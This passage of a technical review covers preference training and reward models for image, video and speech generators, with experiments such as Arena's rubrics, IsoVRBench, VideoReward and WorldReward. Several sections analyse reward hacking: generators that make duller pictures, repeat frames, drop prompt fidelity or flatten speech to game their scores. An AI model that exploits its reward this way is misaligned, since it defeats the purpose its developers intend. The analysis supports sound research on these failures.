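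More votes did help once the rubrics were in place. With the full recipe, the win rate was 53.7% for a reward model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000, 61.1% for 500,000 and 64.2% for the full set. The step from 100,000 to 500,000 is too small to distinguish from chance, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. Training on 100,000 votes with rubrics did ten points better than training on five million without them, because the rubrics added coverage that more votes of the same kind didn't.

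### A veto instead of a bonus

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 cases in which their best FLUX.2-dev model had failed, and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named an illustrator's style. They wrote a detector question for each fault. The realism question compares the picture with one that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, because it is hard to tell from a single picture how much realism is too much.

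The obvious way to use a detector is to add its verdict to the reward. Ban and colleagues used it as a one-sided veto. Let $z$ be the normalised preference score, with an average of zero, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a relevant fault and 0 otherwise. The generator receives

$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0) .$$

A faulty picture loses any credit for being attractive. A clean picture gains nothing for being clean.

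Suppose 80% of pictures are clean, and the program normalises the detector's label like the other rewards. A clean picture then gets a reward of +0.5 and a faulty one gets −2.

| Picture | Preference score | With added bonus | With veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attractive, with garbled text | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Dull and clean | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fairly attractive and clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

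Under the bonus, the dull picture scores higher than the attractive one, so the generator can raise its reward by making duller pictures that satisfy the detector. The veto prevents this. Normalisation makes the bonus worse over time, because once 96% of pictures are clean, a fault subtracts 4.9 points instead of 2, and the rare remaining faults (or false alarms) can dominate the reward.

With Gemini as the judge, the veto version won 63.5% of comparisons against the base model and the bonus version won 52.6%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 56.7% and 47.3%. The veto is therefore clearly the better way to use detectors. But the version without detectors had already reached 64.2%. The veto reduced the two habits but made the results worse in other ways, so there was no net gain. The improvement came when Ban and colleagues averaged the weight changes of the two versions, which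 had failed on largely different prompts. The averaged model reached 66.0%.

### Sixty-nine Elo points

Arena also put the trained models on its public leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which model made which picture. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. By the formula given earlier, this 69-point gap implies that the trained model would win about 60% of comparisons with its base model. Given the ratings' margins of 14 and 13 points, the plausible range is 57% to 62%. This estimate comes from votes against many other models, not from direct comparisons between the two. The table shows it alongside the model judges' verdicts.

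| Trained model | Live votes, converted | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2-dev, without detectors | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| FLUX.2-dev, averaged | 60% | 66% | 57% |
| Ideogram-4, without detectors | 53% | 55% | 62% |

Both judges got the direction right, but neither was consistently closer to the human voters. For FLUX.2-dev, the human figure falls between the two judges' figures. For one of the Ideogram-4 runs, trained on preference and faithfulness, the judges' figures for the same pictures differed by 18 points, enough to reverse the conclusion.

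The Gemini judge's figures should be discounted more heavily, because Gemini models wrote the rubric questions and the judge chose the best of five checkpoints from each run using the same 1,000 prompts as the reported results. On 791 MMRB2 prompts not used in that selection, the version without detectors had a win rate of 56.3%, compared with 64.2% on the original prompts. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to simpler prompts, but some of it may come from the selection. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the smaller differences between recipes may not replicate.

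The blind votes avoid most of these problems and are the best evidence here that a computed score can improve a good generator. However, they come from a company measuring its own models on its own leaderboard. More importantly, the training prompts and votes came from the same website, so the result shows that the recipe suits people who use Arena. A generator for schoolbooks or product catalogues might gain less.

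### The same picture every time

A blind vote between two pictures can't show that a generator makes almost the same picture on every attempt. A score computed from one picture at a time can't show this either, even if it is perfect.

Suppose a generator answers a prompt with a photograph half the time and a watercolour half the time, and 51% of people prefer the photograph. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the photograph's reward is then about 0.04 higher. If the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the base model is only 0.004, the optimal generator produces photographs more than 99.99% of the time, even though 49% of people prefer the watercolour. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues more generally that scoring images individually eventually leaves only the highest-scoring type of image, and concludes that the reward itself has to change.

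*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to biases in the reward model, such as a bias towards one style or towards overexposed pictures, and corrects the score along a direction learned in the reward model's feature space. That should help when the bias is an error, but it wouldn't bring back the watercolours in the example, because their disadvantage is real.

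*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) measures the loss of variety using average distances between generated pictures under LPIPS and DreamSim. It tracks the loss of recognisable content separately, with scores such as ImageReward. Sameness also has causes other than preference training. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) shows that widely used generators already vary surprisingly little when given the same prompt repeatedly, and it recovers some variety by optimising the starting noise, without retraining. A fair test of preference training therefore has to compare the trained generator with its own base model.

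One remedy is to encourage variety during training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) varies the wording of prompts, leaves out pictures with extreme rewards, and adds a reward for differences within each group of pictures. It reports between 4% and 81% more diversity than other methods at the same level of alignment. This range is so wide that the benefit must depend heavily on the comparison.

### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

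A more thorough reply is to score the collection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features. With means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ for the two sets,

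$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma \Sigma')^{1/2}\right) .$$

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) directly penalises a lack of variety in generated images. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If real images have a standard deviation of 1 and the generator's images have the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.2, the FID is 0.64, even if every generated image looks typical.

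FID is usually computed on about 50,000 images, so a single score gives little guidance on which images to reward. Li, Xu and colleagues keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones of the same classes, and compute the FID of the altered set against real images. All 50 new images receive the negative of that FID as their reward. They compare many such groups of 50, train on the best quarter, and replace all 5,000 images every ten steps.

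SiT is a generator that receives one of ImageNet's object classes instead of a written prompt. Training it on FID lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training it on ImageReward instead raised FID to 34.26 and produced odd rainbow patterns and little variety among the pictures. Comparing the two versions by FID was bound to favour the one trained on it. A better check is the same kind of distance computed with features from another network, DINOv2, which FID training also lowered, from 230 to 165.

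However, the gains largely disappeared when the trained generator used the faster sampling method without added randomness, which is the usual choice in practice. Li, Xu and colleagues avoided this with a different generator by training only the weights for averaging eight saved versions of it, but FID improved by much less, from 3.74 to 3.52. The method also uses a collection of real photographs as its target, so it teaches a generator to make images that resemble them, including the dull ones. The collection contains no information about which results people prefer. For an open prompt such as "a melancholy harbour at dusk", a developer would first have to decide what range of pictures is right, and no dataset specifies that.

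### Stopping, staying close, combining and detecting

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In the colourfulness example, it means stopping near $c = 1$, but the score rises throughout, so it can't be used to find that point. For DiT-Reward, the outside grades peaked before the training reward did, so a developer needs a separate judge, or people, to find the peak. Sometimes there is no such peak. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, Gemini preferred the base model to every checkpoint they tested, including the first.

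A penalty for leaving the base model has a similar limit. Suppose colourfulness in the base model has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with $r = c$ as before. The best generator under the penalty has a mean of $0.5 + 0.04/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.08$ the mean is 1.0, and average enjoyment rises from 0.71 to 0.96. At $\beta = 0.02$ the mean is 2.5, and average enjoyment falls to −1.29. The penalty works if $\beta$ is right, but neither the score nor the distance from the base model shows which value is right. Yang, Ma and colleagues used such a penalty in both of their runs, and reward hacking was still visible by about step 1,020.

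Combining scores helps when one measures something another misses, as the rubrics did in Arena's experiments, but adding more scores isn't enough in itself. Ban and colleagues also tried the published DiffusionNFT recipe, which uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP throughout and adds rewards for object checks and legible text in some stages. With Gemini as the judge, the resulting model won 29.0% of comparisons with the base model, while the model trained on PickScore alone won 46.1%.

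In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from pursuing one global target when the highest achievable score differs from prompt to prompt. They write the usual loss as a constant minus the weighted sum of scores. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so this loss pushes the scores up without limit whatever the constant is, and the choice of constant can't cause the problem. Their remedy still makes sense, because it sets a limit. Before training, the base generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt. The method keeps the Pareto front, which is every picture that no other picture matches or beats on all scores and beats on at least one, and trains the generator to bring its scores up to that level. Training stops pushing a picture's scores higher once they reach it, which amounts to early stopping for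 each prompt separately. A later phase uses only the more reliable scores and takes its targets from the generator's own new pictures, so the targets can rise.

Ten annotators preferred this method's pictures to the base model's in 76% of judgements, and to those of a generator trained on a weighted sum of four scores in 80%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, they would prefer the weighted-sum generator's pictures to the base model's only about 45% of the time, although training on the weighted sum had raised HPS for 86% of the test prompts. This estimate is rough because each reported percentage is a multiple of 1/93 and so apparently comes from only 93 judgements.

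Ba and colleagues also use a detector, but to decide when to drop a reward model rather than as a veto. At intervals, GPT-4o checks sample pictures for early signs of the damage typical of each reward model. If it finds them, the program drops that reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the checks made up 0.4% of the training cost. The detector needs examples of the damage for comparison, which Ba and colleagues collected beforehand by letting each reward model begin to fail. Arena's vetoes also came from inspecting failures, so both methods require someone to recognise a fault in the pictures before a program can check for it.

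## Video: preferences about motion and order

The simplest way to score a video is to score each frame with an image reward model and take the average. For a prompt $x$ and a clip with frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$,

$$R(x, f) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, f_t) .$$

Averaging an image model's scores over the frames of a video ignores their order. If a clip of a glass falling and shattering is cut into pieces and shuffled, the copy has the same frames and gets the same average. The preference function then returns ½ for the two clips, even though any viewer would find the comparison easy. A better image model can't fix this, because averaging its scores would still ignore the order.

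A generator trained on the average frame score can also maximize it by repeating its best frame for the whole clip. For example, a clip whose three frames score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 averages 0.6, but a clip that repeats the third frame averages 0.7.

A comparison between videos therefore has to cover several things that a comparison between pictures leaves out:

- smoothness, or whether a runner moves steadily or jerks from pose to pose
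- the order of events, such as the fall coming before the shattering
- physical plausibility, for example whether a dropped ball speeds up
- persistence, so that a dog that walks behind a tree comes out as the same dog
- response to camera commands, where the user of an interactive generator steers the view

Smoothness, persistence and response to commands need different evidence. Smoothness is visible in neighbouring frames, but the total squared difference between them, $\sum_t \|f_{t+1} - f_t\|^2$, is the same when the clip runs backwards, so it doesn't distinguish a glass shattering from one reassembling itself. Judging persistence may require comparing frames several seconds apart, and judging the response to a command requires knowing the command.

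### VideoReward

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons of whole clips. Twelve generators made 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs. They judged each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, and could declare a tie on any of the three.

The same annotators also rated every clip from 1 to 5, which allowed a direct test of the two formats. A reward model trained on the comparisons predicted held-out choices better than one trained on the ratings, at every size of training set. The held-out labels were also comparisons, which favours the first model. But Liu and colleagues give another good reason for the result. Annotators could often tell two clips apart even when they had given both the same rating.

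VideoReward is a small vision-language model that reads the video first and then the prompt. Its scores for visual quality and motion come from two markers placed between the video and the prompt. Because the model reads from left to right, these markers can use only the video. A third marker, after the prompt, gives the score for how well the video matches the prompt. If a model takes all three scores from one place at the end, the same video can get a different visual-quality score when the prompt changes.

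Liu and colleagues handle ties with Rao and Kupper's model, setting its threshold so that two clips with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of a tie. A version trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gave considerably different scores to many pairs that annotators had called equal, while the tie model scored those pairs nearly equally.

VideoReward matched 73.6% of people's overall choices on VideoGen-RewardBench, its developers' own test of videos from recent generators. VideoScore, an earlier model, reached 71.7% on GenAI-Bench, which uses older two-second clips. It reached only 50.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench, roughly chance, so a scoring model can evidently stop being useful within one generation of video models.

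Liu and colleagues then labelled pairs with VideoReward and used them to train a flow-matching generator with a version of DPO. They compared the direct conversion from Diffusion-DPO, which multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$, with a constant $\beta$. Here $t$ runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise. The three middle columns give the share of prompts for which VideoReward scored the trained generator's clip above the base model's. VBench is an outside benchmark.

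| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt | VBench total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.2 |
| Imitating the winning clips | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.3 |
| DPO, $\beta$ times $(1-t)^2$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
| DPO, constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

The third row shows reward hacking that a single score would have hidden. The training reward was the average of the three scores, and the generator raised two of them while following the prompt less closely. The far better result in the last row, 91%, mostly means that the generator learned what VideoReward rewards, because VideoReward both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. VBench rose by only 0.2 points, though a human comparison on one set of prompts also favoured the trained generator. Longer training badly damaged the videos, so Liu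 and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. They also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

### Changing one property at a time

Clips from different generators differ in sharpness, content, motion and much else, so a reward model's correct prediction doesn't show which difference it was based on. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) mostly avoids this problem with a test of 8,000 pairs. Each pair consists of a generated clip, the anchor, and a copy made worse by a known change. The anchor is always the correct choice, so no one has to label the pairs individually.

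Each of the eight kinds of change has 1,000 pairs. Li and colleagues tested nine reward models and two general vision-language models, and had people judge 45 pairs of each kind.

| Change to the anchor | Property | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut into six segments and shuffled | Motion | 60.8% | 58.9% | 100% |
| Only 8–12 frames kept, each held until the next | Motion | 71.6% | 64.7% | 93% |
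| Motion regenerated between fixed frames | Motion | 84.7% | 57.5% | 100% |
| One detail of the prompt changed, then rendered again | Match to prompt | 78.9% | 71.4% | 98% |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 80.5% | 77.1% | 84% |
| Weaker generator continues the first frame | Overall | 76.3% | 69.6% | 98% |
| Weaker generator, same prompt | Overall | 89.6% | 85.5% | 98% |
| Weakest generator, same prompt | Overall | 81.6% | 76.0% | 100% |

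VideoReward was the best reward model on all three motion tests, but it scored the shuffled clip higher in about two of five pairs, while people never preferred the shuffled clip. PickScore led on one of the generator tests but fell to 45.0% on shuffled clips. Because it scores frames separately, it should have tied on every shuffled pair. However, it samples only six frames from each clip, so it presumably scored different frames from the two copies.

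Some of the lowest scores are low partly because ties count as errors. VisionReward scored 27.7% on shuffled clips, but 47.4% when ties are excluded. Without ties, the nine models range from 43.0% to 61.0%, which is still close to guessing.

The shuffled copies also contain up to five sudden jumps where segments meet, so a judge could pass by noticing a jump, without knowing what should happen first. The models' failure is therefore more basic than a failure to understand events, and a model that passes may have learned only to spot cuts.

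To check whether the models see too few frames, Li and colleagues repeated the two tests that reuse the anchor's own frames, sampling between 4 and 48 frames. On average, going from four frames to the most each model could take added 4.4 points on held frames and 1.5 on shuffled ones. VideoReward, which normally samples ten frames from a five-second clip, was the exception. It gained 16.9 points on shuffled clips to reach 66.1%, the highest result of any model, while GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points. Dense sampling makes held frames easier to spot because identical frames appear side by side, but detecting a shuffle requires the model to relate frames that are far apart.

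### Recognising the generator

Across the nine reward models, none of five published benchmarks correlated significantly with accuracy on shuffled clips, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.37. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could still exist. One of the benchmarks, VideoGen-RewardBench, did have a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on a different motion test, which used held frames.

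GenAI-Bench ranked the nine models in the same order as the test with a weaker generator and the same prompt. To see how far the generator's identity could explain the labels in such benchmarks, Li and colleagues wrote a rule that uses no information from the videos themselves. For each pair, it picks the generator that beat the other more often in the rest of the data. The rule matched 74.1% of GenAI-Bench's labels and 77.4% of VideoGen-RewardBench's, compared with 69.9% and 73.2% for VideoReward.

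This doesn't prove that reward models use the shortcut. Better generators make better videos, so a perfect judge would often agree with the rule. There is weak evidence that VideoReward uses it. On another benchmark, it overrated both generators included in its training data and underrated both that weren't. But with only four generators, that pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

A reward model that had learned only to recognise which generator made a video would be useless for training, because all the candidates in a training group come from the same generator and the model could not rank them.

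### Training on constructed pairs

Li and colleagues used the same program to make 160,000 training pairs, then trained two reward models with VideoReward's architecture. IsoVRM-Q2 learned only from the constructed pairs, while IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward's weights and so also drew on human labels. The table shows agreement with human choices, excluding ties.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | MJ-Bench-Video |
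| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoReward (human labels) | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 (constructed labels) | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| IsoVRM-VR (both) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% |

Constructed labels beat human ones on one benchmark and lost on three, by two to five points. That is a strong result for data that needed people only to check 45 examples of each change. Using both kinds of label was best on three of the four benchmarks, although the 2.6-point lead on MJ-Bench-Video amounts to three pairs out of 116. Most of the benefit came from the five changes that keep the same generator. Without the other three changes, IsoVRM-Q2 lost less than two points on each of the three benchmarks where Li and colleagues tested this.

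They then trained a video generator on each reward model, and people compared the results on 80 prompts in three rounds. The generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 beat the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of comparisons, or by about 43 Elo points, and the one trained with IsoVRM-VR beat it in 57.1%. Even if all 240 judgements behind each figure were independent, chance alone would usually give a result between 44% and 56%. Agreement between the three rounds was low, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results suggest that constructed labels were no worse than human ones and perhaps better. Nobody compared the three generators with the untrained one, so the study can't show how much the training itself helped.

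VBench-2.0 did include the untrained generator, which averaged 47.3. The average rose to 49.0 after training with VideoReward, 49.8 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 51.5 with IsoVRM-VR. Much of the difference came from one of the benchmark's eighteen parts, which tests whether a scene stays consistent from different viewpoints. Without that part, IsoVRM-VR would average less than VideoReward. On the part about the order of motions, the untrained generator scored 19.9 and the three trained ones scored between 13.8 and 17.7.

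A likely reason for this is that the generator doesn't make shuffled clips. Both new reward models had become good at spotting them (84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts), but the generator can't learn from that ability if none of the eight candidates for a prompt is shuffled. Its real mistakes with order, such as a person sitting down before reaching the chair, look quite different from shuffled clips.

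### When a constructed label can replace a human one

Li and colleagues set three conditions for a controlled test of a property. People must notice the change to the clip and prefer the intended version. The change must affect only the property being tested. The altered clip must also be plausible as a generator's output, with no artefact that reveals the alteration.

A human check tested whether people could see the differences between clips. Agreement with the label was lowest, at 84%, for the clip made with fewer denoising steps. The size of the reduction in steps matters, since most reward models gained between 7 and 14 points when the number of steps fell from 16 to 8.

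Confinement turned out to be hard even for people. For clips with regenerated motion, raters judged the anchor's *visual quality* better in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they saw single frames from such pairs, they never preferred the anchor. In a larger check, they called 41 of 45 frame pairs equal. Poor motion had apparently made the whole clip look worse to them. Human labels for separate properties, such as those behind VideoReward, may therefore be less separate than they seem, and a constructed label can be the cleaner of the two. (The three changes of generator give up confinement on purpose, to imitate existing benchmarks.)

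Li and colleagues report no separate test of plausibility, and one result casts doubt on whether their reward models judge it. On new prompts, both trained models reached at least 99% on six of the eight changes, including the one where people managed only 84%. The models may be more sensitive than people. But because the anchor always wins, a model can also succeed by learning the traces that each kind of editing leaves, which shouldn't affect preference if viewers can't see them.

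Even a label that meets all three conditions shows only that an intact clip is better than a damaged one. It can't show which of two intact clips better suits a viewer's taste, or how much jerkiness a viewer would accept for a closer match to the prompt. Li and colleagues chose this trade-off themselves in their training runs, giving prompt match twice the weight of either visual quality or motion.

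### Looking for faults in single frames

Some faults are hard to construct on demand, such as an extra arm that appears for a few frames during a jump. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Frames*, had people mark such faults in real outputs. Their reward model, REACT, judges one frame at a time because a deformed hand is visible in a single frame, and a video model sampling two frames a second can miss it. Image models don't transfer well either, because faults in generated pictures tend to be sharp, while those in video frames are often blurred and broken up by motion.

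To train REACT, 34 specialists compared about 15,000 pairs of frames, taken at the same moment from two videos of the same prompt. They drew boxes around the faults and sorted them into eight types, including extra limbs, deformed faces and objects that pass through each other. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out reasoning that led to these labels. REACT first learned to imitate the reasoning, and then learned by reinforcement from the human comparisons and from a reward for naming faults,

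$$0.6\,n_{\text{right}} - 0.2\,(n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{missing}}) .$$

The formula rewards REACT for naming too many faults. Naming a fault that is there adds 0.6 to the score and missing it subtracts 0.2, a difference of 0.8. Naming a fault that isn't there subtracts 0.2. If REACT assigns a fault probability $p$, naming it raises the expected score whenever $0.8p > 0.2(1-p)$, which is true when $p$ is above 20%. This may suit a detector meant to catch rare damage.

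REACT searches for the frames most likely to contain a fault instead of averaging over the whole clip, so one bad moment can affect the score. It still can't detect frames in the wrong order, because every frame of a shuffled clip can be flawless. Wang, Liao and colleagues present REACT as a supplement to video-level scores.

### Judging a video before it is finished

All these models need a finished video, or at least clean frames. But motion and layout take shape early in denoising, so a developer who could spot a poor video then would save the computation needed to finish it. *Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generator to judge these unfinished videos. Its reward model, PRISM, passes the noisy, compressed video through the first blocks of a frozen generator, and a small trainable network turns the resulting internal features into a score. The network learns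 from human-labelled pairs, with both videos in a pair at the same noise level.

The table gives accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties. The noise level runs from 0 for a finished video to about 1,000. UnifiedReward is a general vision-language reward model.

| Reward model | Noise 949 | Noise 699 | Noise 299 | Finished video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoReward | 51.7% | 52.6% | 59.9% | 72.4% |
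| UnifiedReward | 50.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% | 77.4% |
| PRISM, 14-billion-parameter generator | 69.9% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The other two models never trained on noisy videos, so their collapse is unsurprising. PRISM's 69.9% for videos that are almost pure noise is remarkable, but it calls for some caution. On this benchmark, the names of the two generators predict 77.4% of the labels, and traces of the generator might survive the noise. Choosing among candidates from one generator is a fairer test. Wu and colleagues report that picking the best candidate after a few denoising steps reduced the computation needed for sampling by up to ten times, and beat the strongest ordinary reward model with a third to a quarter of the computation.

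Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, go further and do without the extra network. Because the score in DPO depends on an output's probability, for which the denoising error can stand in, a generator that has been through DPO is already a reward model, with

$$\hat r(x, y) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] ,$$

where $\ell$ is the tuned generator's error on the video minus the base model's, as before, and the average runs over noise levels. A video scores well if tuning made the generator better at denoising it. Because the average splits into separate noise levels, the method also gives a score for each step, which could help with the problem of applying one verdict to every step.

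Fu and colleagues report better accuracy on held-out pairs than both vision-language judges and models that use a generator's features. They acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, since the denoising error gives only a bound on the probability. Another weakness is that DPO can raise the winner's error as long as it raises the loser's by more. The formula still ranks the two correctly, but a third video whose error hasn't changed gets a score of zero and beats both, even though nobody has compared it with anything. The score should be safe for ranking videos that resemble the training pairs, but the risk grows when a second generator trains on it and starts producing videos unlike those pairs.

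### Criteria written before the video exists

A vision-language judge that grades finished videos gives nearly all of them high grades. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, to grade 240 videos from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.75, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and about three-quarters of the pairs in a companion test ended in a tie.

They combined two remedies. The judge's grade becomes a probability-weighted average, as in Q-Align. The judge also follows a rubric of weighted criteria, which the same model writes from the prompt and the property to be judged, such as lighting or pacing. The model writes the rubric without access to the video, so it can't relax the criteria for a weak clip, but the rubric also can't cover a fault that nobody would have expected from the prompt. With both remedies the standard deviation rose to 0.47, and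 after training it reached 1.33.

RewardVerse was trained on only 30 human-labelled pairs for each of 16 properties. Its average correlation with human ratings on these was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on the same 480 pairs without a rubric. With so few pairs, however, it was less accurate on visual quality in VideoGen-RewardBench, reaching 66.0%, compared with 75.6% for VideoReward, which was trained on 182,000 pairs.

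When used as a reward for improving a generator's visual quality, RewardVerse raised a VBench measure of image quality from 0.640 to 0.653, while VideoReward raised it to 0.648. The two differed more in their side effects on VBench's score for matching the prompt, which rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse and fell to 0.392 with VideoReward.

Tang and colleagues chose to score videos one at a time because the untrained judge, when shown two at once, often changed its choice when their order changed. This happened in 79% of 48 pairs, and in 56% when the judge had a rubric. Choosing at random would give 50%. In another of their tests, the same side-by-side method with a rubric got all 30 pairs right, but a strong preference for one position would produce that result if the better video were always in that position.

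### Did the camera turn left?

Training can make side-by-side judgments of videos much less sensitive to the order in which the videos are presented, as it did for one reward model for interactive video. In a camera-controlled world model, the user supplies a picture and a series of commands such as "forward" or "turn left", and the model generates the view as the camera moves. The same change on screen may be right or wrong depending on the command.

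An earlier training method, WorldCompass, used two rewards. One compared the camera's path, estimated from the frames, with the commands, and the other used HPSv3 to score individual frames. This improved the response to commands, but colours shifted in later frames and textures became inconsistent. HPSv3 can't detect a gradual change of colour if every frame still looks attractive.

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces both rewards with one vision-language judge. The judge divides two videos into chunks of four commands and compares them chunk by chunk. For each command, it checks the start, middle and end frames for the expected change. For example, objects should get larger when the camera moves forward and move down the screen when it tilts up. In each chunk, the judge picks one winner for obeying the commands and one for visual quality, and a vote across the chunks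 decides the result. Voting prevents one striking moment from deciding the result, but a video that fails badly in the last of six chunks can still win by five votes to one.

Most of the training labels came from other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 100,000 chunks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 checked its work and revised 42% of the records, and people confirmed 87% of a sample of the revisions. On 760 human-labelled pairs, a judge trained on Gemini's verdicts alone averaged 68.7%, about the same as Gemini itself. The agent's corrections raised this to 75.9% and human review to 77.3%. The finished judge's training included swapped copies, and putting the videos in random order lowered its average by only about one point. As with image judges, that average doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

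Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained the same generator as WorldCompass in the same way, changing only the reward. Three people judged each of 200 pairs of long videos. They preferred the new version's visual quality in 48.9% of judgements and WorldCompass's in 25.2%, and the rest were ties. For obeying commands, the figures were 39.8% and 34.8%. The gain was larger for visual quality, which the old reward had scored one frame at a time.

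The same judgements offer a rare check on a reward model after a generator has trained on it. WorldReward agreed with individual human verdicts 70.3% of the time on commands and 72.9% on visual quality. GPT-5.5, which the generator had not trained against directly, agreed 69.1% and 72.0% of the time. If the generator had learned to exploit WorldReward's mistakes, WorldReward should have agreed with people noticeably less often than GPT-5.5 did. However, GPT-5.5 had corrected WorldReward's training labels, so the two may share some mistakes.

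## Sound: speech, sound effects and music

Sound generators produce speech from a script, or sound effects and music from a written description. Developers train them on five main kinds of signal, none of which reflects everything listeners notice.

| Signal | What it measures | What it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from a clean recording | Closeness to a known target | Good outputs that differ from the target |
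| Predicted listener rating | How a panel would rate the sound by itself | The script or description |
| Text–audio similarity (CLAP) | Match between the sound and its description | Much of the sound quality, and often the order of events |
| Word error rate | Words that a speech recogniser gets wrong | Everything except the words |
| Model trained on listeners' choices | Which clip listeners would pick | Whatever its listeners couldn't judge |

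Squared error works even worse for sound than for images. If a copy of a pure 1,000-hertz tone starts half a millisecond late, which is half a cycle, each of its peaks meets a trough of the original. The squared error is then four times the tone's power, while the squared error of silence equals the tone's power. A preference function based on this distance therefore ranks silence above a copy that sounds identical to the original.

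PESQ avoids this by comparing the two recordings through a model of human hearing. But PESQ fails on speech from modern neural vocoders, the networks that generate the final waveform, according to Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*. NISQA predicts a listener's rating of speech without any reference, and Audiobox-Aesthetics and SongEval do the same for music. CLAP, named after the image model CLIP, turns a description and a sound into two vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them.

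Training on preferences is fairly new for sound. Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers in March 2025 and found only 30 that used it.

### Two readings of one sentence

Suppose two actors read "He thought you were coming on Friday." One speaks in a level voice. The other stresses "thought", which tells the listener that he was wrong. A speech recogniser transcribes both readings correctly. The word error rate is

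$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words in the transcript and $N$ is the number of words in the script. It is zero for both readings. The reward in the *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), $\exp(-k \cdot \mathrm{WER})$ for a positive constant $k$, is therefore 1 for both, and the preference function returns ½.

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a speech generator with GRPO, the language-model method that Flow-GRPO adapts. The reward was higher when the recogniser made fewer character errors and assigned the script a higher probability. Errors fell, but the speech became monotone. A tie between two readings shouldn't by itself make speech flatter, because it favours neither. Adding a reward for similarity to the target speaker's voice made training less stable and increased the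 errors.

A likely reason is that the recogniser makes more errors on expressive readings. Suppose it transcribes three level readings in a group correctly and gets one word of seven wrong in the fourth, which is expressive. After normalisation, each level reading has an advantage of 0.58 and the expressive one has −1.73. If the recogniser gets all four right, every advantage is zero, so the generator learns only from groups with unequal errors, and those would tend to favour level speech.

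### Rewards for intonation

One remedy is to measure what the recogniser misses. According to *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025), generators also tend to slow down because slow speech is easier to recognise. The paper adds a reward of $-|T_i - T_m|/T_m$, where $T_i$ is the length of a reading and $T_m$ is the median length in its group. This discourages a reading that is slower than the others. But the reward stays the same if every reading takes twice as long, so it doesn't penalise the generator for slowing down overall.

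The same paper rewards variation in pitch, which would distinguish the two readings of the Friday sentence. But a voice whose pitch varied at random would also earn this reward. *GSRM* (2026) presents a speech reward model that rates the intensity of expression and its correctness separately, and *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis.

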